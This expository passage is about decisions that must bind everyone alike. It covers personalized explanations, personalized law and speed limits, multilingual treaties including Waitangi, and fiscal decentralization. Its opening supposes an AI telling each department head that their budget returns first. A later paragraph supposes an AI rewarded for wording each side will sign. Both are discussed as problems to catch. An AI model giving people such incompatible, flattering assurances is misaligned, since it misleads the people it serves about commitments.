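Suppose a company cuts the training budgets of its legal, research and sales departments, and an AI system explains the cut to the head of each. It tells each of them that their department will be first in line when money returns. The company can keep at most one of these promises. The earlier test for accurate views would catch the problem, because the decision doesn't set an order for restoring the budgets.

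Explanations can also conflict even when every sentence in them is true. Suppose the group chose to meet on Tuesday because seven of its twelve members preferred it and because Ann collects her children on Thursdays. The assistant mentions only the children to Ann and only the majority to Bob. Ann concludes that childcare takes priority, while Bob concludes that the majority decides. The next month, seven people prefer Thursday. Ann expects the group to avoid that day, Bob expects it to meet then, and each can cite the assistant's explanation in support.

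A reason given for a decision can work like a promise about later decisions. Each person can reasonably infer commitments from the explanation they receive, and the group must be able to honour all of these commitments together, so checking each explanation separately against the decision isn't enough.

One solution is to give everyone the same statement of the reasons that will count in future decisions, and personalize only the explanation of how this decision affects each reader. But people often support a decision for different reasons, and agreeing on a shared reason may be harder than agreeing on the decision itself. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such decisions "incompletely theorized agreements". A group that agrees on Tuesday, for example, could record only the date and add that the choice sets no precedent.

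### Different duties for different people

Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021), in *Personalized Law*, propose that algorithms set different legal duties for different people, though a law might seem to need the same content for everyone it binds. Ben-Shahar (2022) describes each person under such a system as "a pool of one". Ben-Shahar and Porat's basic argument is that a personalized rule is more precise. It takes more of the relevant circumstances into account, so it serves the law's purpose better.

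*What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (University of Chicago Law School, 2022) uses speed limits as a prominent example. Each driver would receive their own limit directly, so an experienced driver on a familiar route in sunshine could go faster than a novice in an unfamiliar city in the rain. Ben-Shahar points out that if such data-driven rules cut 40,000 annual road deaths by a hypothetical 30 per cent, they would save 12,000 lives a year.

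Drivers would not get the limits they prefer. The state would apply one formula to everybody's circumstances, and that formula is a common outcome. In a simple model, driving one kilometre at speed v costs a/v in lost time and rᵢv² in expected accident damage, where rᵢ measures driver i's riskiness. The total cost is lowest when

−a/v² + 2rᵢv = 0, so vᵢ = (a/2rᵢ)^(1/3)

If this gives an experienced driver a limit of 100 kilometres per hour, a novice with twice the risk gets 79.

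| Driver | Limit at the original value of time (km/h) | Limit if time counts half as much (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 100 | 79 |
| Novice | 79 | 63 |

Better data about drivers can improve the estimate of rᵢ, but it can't determine what a, the value of time relative to safety, should be. People may disagree about that as strongly as they do about an ordinary speed limit. Letting drivers choose their own a wouldn't solve this, because someone in a hurry would also endanger everyone else on the road.

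One driver's limit also affects how useful another's is. On a road without room to overtake, an experienced driver who catches up with the novice has to slow down to 79. Where drivers can overtake, different limits lead to more overtaking. In *Accounting for Spatial Effects and Social Norms in Making Algorithmic Law*, Gao (2026) argues that proposals for personalized law overlook such interactions and that coordination is the central challenge. Gao wants lawmakers to design everyone's rules together, and expects this would often favour uniform laws.

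The rule about which side of the road to drive on can't be split into individual versions. If each of n drivers had their own rule, there would be 2ⁿ possible combinations of left and right, and all but two would put some drivers on a collision course. However skilled the drivers are, their safety depends on everyone using the same side.

Some binding rules can therefore be personalized. A duty can vary from person to person when others can act safely without knowing which version applies to the person they are dealing with. Ben-Shahar and Porat accept that uniform rules help traffic, trade and litigation run smoothly, and they list lost coordination as a danger of their proposal.

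### Equal treatment

Ben-Shahar argues that identical rules often have unequal effects, in reply to the many people who would object that the law should treat everyone alike. A 100-dollar parking fine burdens a poor driver much more than a rich one, which is why Finland bases some traffic fines on disposable income. He adds that wealthy and educated people benefit most from consumer protections that apply to everyone.

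This reply works well for fines, but less well for rules based on predictions. In *But What Is Personalized Law?*, Mayson (2022) warns that rules driven by big data are likely to have a disparate racial impact. Ben-Shahar's answer is to use more data about each person, so that no single trait has much influence. That may reduce errors, but a postcode, an income and a shopping history can together reveal someone's race even if nobody enters it.

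*The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024) adds that uniform rules can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect. If a town lowers the speed limit for everyone, all its drivers have the same complaint, but if an algorithm lowers it for only some of them, they may never find out who else is affected. Publishing average limits for different groups would help, though an individual driver would still struggle to show that her own limit was unfair. *Unstable Personalized Law* (Gillis 2024) points out that the predictions behind such rules can be unstable over time, so her limit might also change while she drives exactly as before.

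### Manipulation

People can also change their behaviour to get a better rule. In their chapter *Manipulation*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) distinguish three ways: someone might avoid learning a skill that would bring stricter duties, pretend to have different traits, or act through someone the law treats more favourably. For example, a surgeon might skip a course because better-trained surgeons face a higher standard of care.

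In *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021) imagine a health system that gives liver transplants to the sickest patients first. One patient drinks a bottle of champagne to damage his liver and move up the queue. He would have no reason to do this if the system gave transplants in the order patients requested them. Barry and colleagues expect personalized law to be useful but doubt that it can match people to rules as precisely as its supporters hope.

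Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that a single trait usually has only a small effect on a person's rule, and that lawmakers can rely on traits nobody can manipulate where the problem is serious. Relying on such traits makes the equality objection harder to answer, because they include age, ethnic origin and place of birth, which people can't easily change, and rules based on them are the most likely to be discriminatory.

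Individual speed limits give people better incentives than the surgeon's standard of care, because a driver who improves earns a higher limit. However, she could drive carefully only while the system is assessing her.

### Public knowledge of the law

If each driver had a personal speed limit shown only on the dashboard, instead of a shared limit posted on a road sign, a pedestrian deciding whether to cross wouldn't know how fast an approaching car was allowed to go, and a witness to an accident couldn't tell whether the car had been speeding. Mayson also mentions that people might lose the communal experience of obeying shared rules.

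The government could publish the formula, but Barry and colleagues note that transparency also makes manipulation easier. A better compromise would be a public maximum, such as 50 kilometres per hour in towns, with personal limits allowed only below it. Pedestrians could then rely on the maximum, but skilled drivers would lose the chance to go faster, which was part of the appeal of personal limits.

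Coglianese (2022), in *Moving Toward Personalized Law*, argues that personalized law only needs to be better than today's imperfect rules, not perfect. That standard is fair, but people can disagree about what counts as better. Ben-Shahar and Porat present precision as useful for any goal a lawmaker may have. Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, disagrees, arguing that personalized law fits most naturally with welfarism, the view that rules should be judged only by their effect on people's well-being. Someone who values a common speed limit as a sign of equal citizenship would count its disappearance as a loss even if fewer people died.

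### Treaties in several languages

A rule with the same content for everyone can still exist in several languages. In a translated meeting, the speech is the source and the translations are views. A treaty can have several official texts, none of which is merely a translation of another. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, governs how to read them. Law Council of Australia's *Navigating the complexities of language and cultural interpretation in international law* sets out its rules:

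1. Every text that the parties have authenticated has equal authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one of them prevails.
2. A version in any other language is authentic only if the treaty provides for this or the parties agree to it.
3. The law presumes that a term has the same meaning in every authentic text.
4. If a comparison reveals a difference, the interpreter first applies the ordinary methods of interpretation in Articles 31 and 32, which cover wording, context, purpose and, where necessary, the history of the drafting. If the difference remains and no text prevails, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, in light of the treaty's purpose.

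States can read a treaty in different languages while sharing one set of obligations. If they agree, for instance, that the English text prevails, it governs wherever the other versions differ from it. This makes disputes simpler to resolve, but a country that works in another language is bound by wording its officials may know only through translation.

In practice, interpreters don't always treat the texts equally. The UN Watercourses Convention has six equally authentic texts, and according to its *Article 37*, courts often prefer the clearest text or the one in the language they know best. Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, calls the certainty offered by Article 33 a "mere veneer". An AI system fluent in all six languages could at least compare every text, but if two differed in meaning, it would still have to pick a meaning, and the countries bound by the treaty might not accept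 its choice.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

In February 1840, representatives of the British Crown and Māori chiefs began signing a treaty at Waitangi in New Zealand. The missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward had translated the English draft into Māori overnight. The two texts differ on what authority the chiefs gave up and what they kept:

| | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1: what the chiefs ceded | "Sovereignty" | *kāwanatanga*, usually translated as governorship or government |
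| Article 2: what the Crown guaranteed | Possession of lands, forests, fisheries and other property | *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chieftainship, over lands, villages and everything they treasured |

A chief reading the Māori text could reasonably expect to keep authority over his own people while a British governor kept order among the settlers. Officials reading the English text could conclude that Britain now ruled everyone. About 540 chiefs signed, all but 39 of them on the Māori text. Historians disagree about whether the translators chose their words to make the treaty easier to accept.

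Article 33 does not govern the dispute, because the Vienna Convention applies only to treaties made between states after it came into force. Its method would also be hard to apply, because the texts differ on who holds final authority, and a meaning halfway between them might be one that neither side accepted in 1840.

In 1975, New Zealand created the Waitangi Tribunal and gave it the task of interpreting both texts. The tribunal concluded in 2014 that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. Its findings are generally not binding, and the government maintained that the Crown is sovereign.

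An AI system that helps two parties reach an agreement could make the same problem common if its developers reward it for finding words that each side will sign. Before signing, the parties can have an independent translator put each version back into the other language. In 1840, translating the Māori version back into English would probably have produced "government" where the English version said "sovereignty". The chiefs and the Crown would then have had to negotiate over the authority itself, and might have failed to agree.

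### Smaller groups with their own rules

When a decision must have the same content for everyone it binds, people can still reduce the disagreement by dividing into groups that decide separately. The economist Wallace Oates analysed this option in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralization theorem concerns local public services and rests on three conditions:

- What one community provides has no effect on residents of the others.
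- Local provision costs no more than central provision.
- A central government would provide the same level everywhere.

Under these conditions, letting each community provide its own efficient level leaves people at least as well off overall as any uniform level would. This is because a community could always choose the uniform level, and would choose a different one only when its residents gain on balance.

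Suppose two towns with three residents each are choosing how many hours a day their libraries will be open. The residents of the first town want 2, 4 and 9 hours, and those of the second want 3, 8 and 10. A resident's loss is the square of the difference between the actual hours and the hours they want.

| Arrangement | Hours in the first town | Hours in the second town | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
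| One rule for both towns | 6 | 6 | 58 |
| Each town decides | 5 | 7 | 52 |
| Each town decides after two residents swap places | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Letting each town decide removes only 6 of the 58 points, because most of the disagreement is between residents of the same town. The total falls much further if the resident who wants 9 hours moves to the second town and the one who wants 3 moves to the first.

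Charles Tiebout proposed this kind of sorting in 1956, in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, to answer Samuelson's worry that people would misstate what they want from a public good. If people move to the community whose taxes and services they prefer, their choice of home reveals their preferences, much as buying bread does. Lindahl's personal prices, by contrast, depend on what people report. Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what each community offers, have many communities to choose from and earn the same income wherever they live. Like Oates, he also assumed that one community's services don't affect another.

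AI could weaken Oates's third condition. A central government with good enough estimates of what each town wants could set different library hours for each, and the theorem would then give no reason to prefer local control. The towns might still want it, because a central government that knows their preferences can still ignore them.

### Where splitting the group stops working

A town can choose its own library hours without harming anyone elsewhere, but if it lets a factory pollute a river, people downstream suffer under a rule they had no part in making. Even road rules can differ between countries, with traffic keeping left in Thailand and right in Laos. At the bridges between them, drivers change sides at controlled crossings, which would be impossible at every street corner.

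Sharing can also be cheaper. Suppose the cost of the second library is equivalent to 30 points of loss. After the two residents move, separate libraries are worth paying for because they reduce the loss by 54 points compared with one rule for all. Before the move they reduce it by only 6, so the towns would do better to share. This is also why very small communities rarely run their own hospital or court.

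Leaving is also a burden. Each of the two residents would gain 16 points by swapping towns, so neither will move if the burden of moving is 20 points. Yet the two moves together would reduce the total loss by 48 points, 8 more than their combined burden of 40. The residents who stay gain the remaining 16 points because the opening hours shift towards what they want, but the movers have no reason to count this.

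Moving house also means leaving friends, schools and jobs, and people with little money or the wrong passport may be unable to move. They remain under rules that suit the people who could have left. AI services, too, differ in how easy they are to leave. Someone who dislikes how a public chatbot behaves can switch to another in minutes, but an employee who objects to how the company's assistant assigns shifts may have to find a new job.
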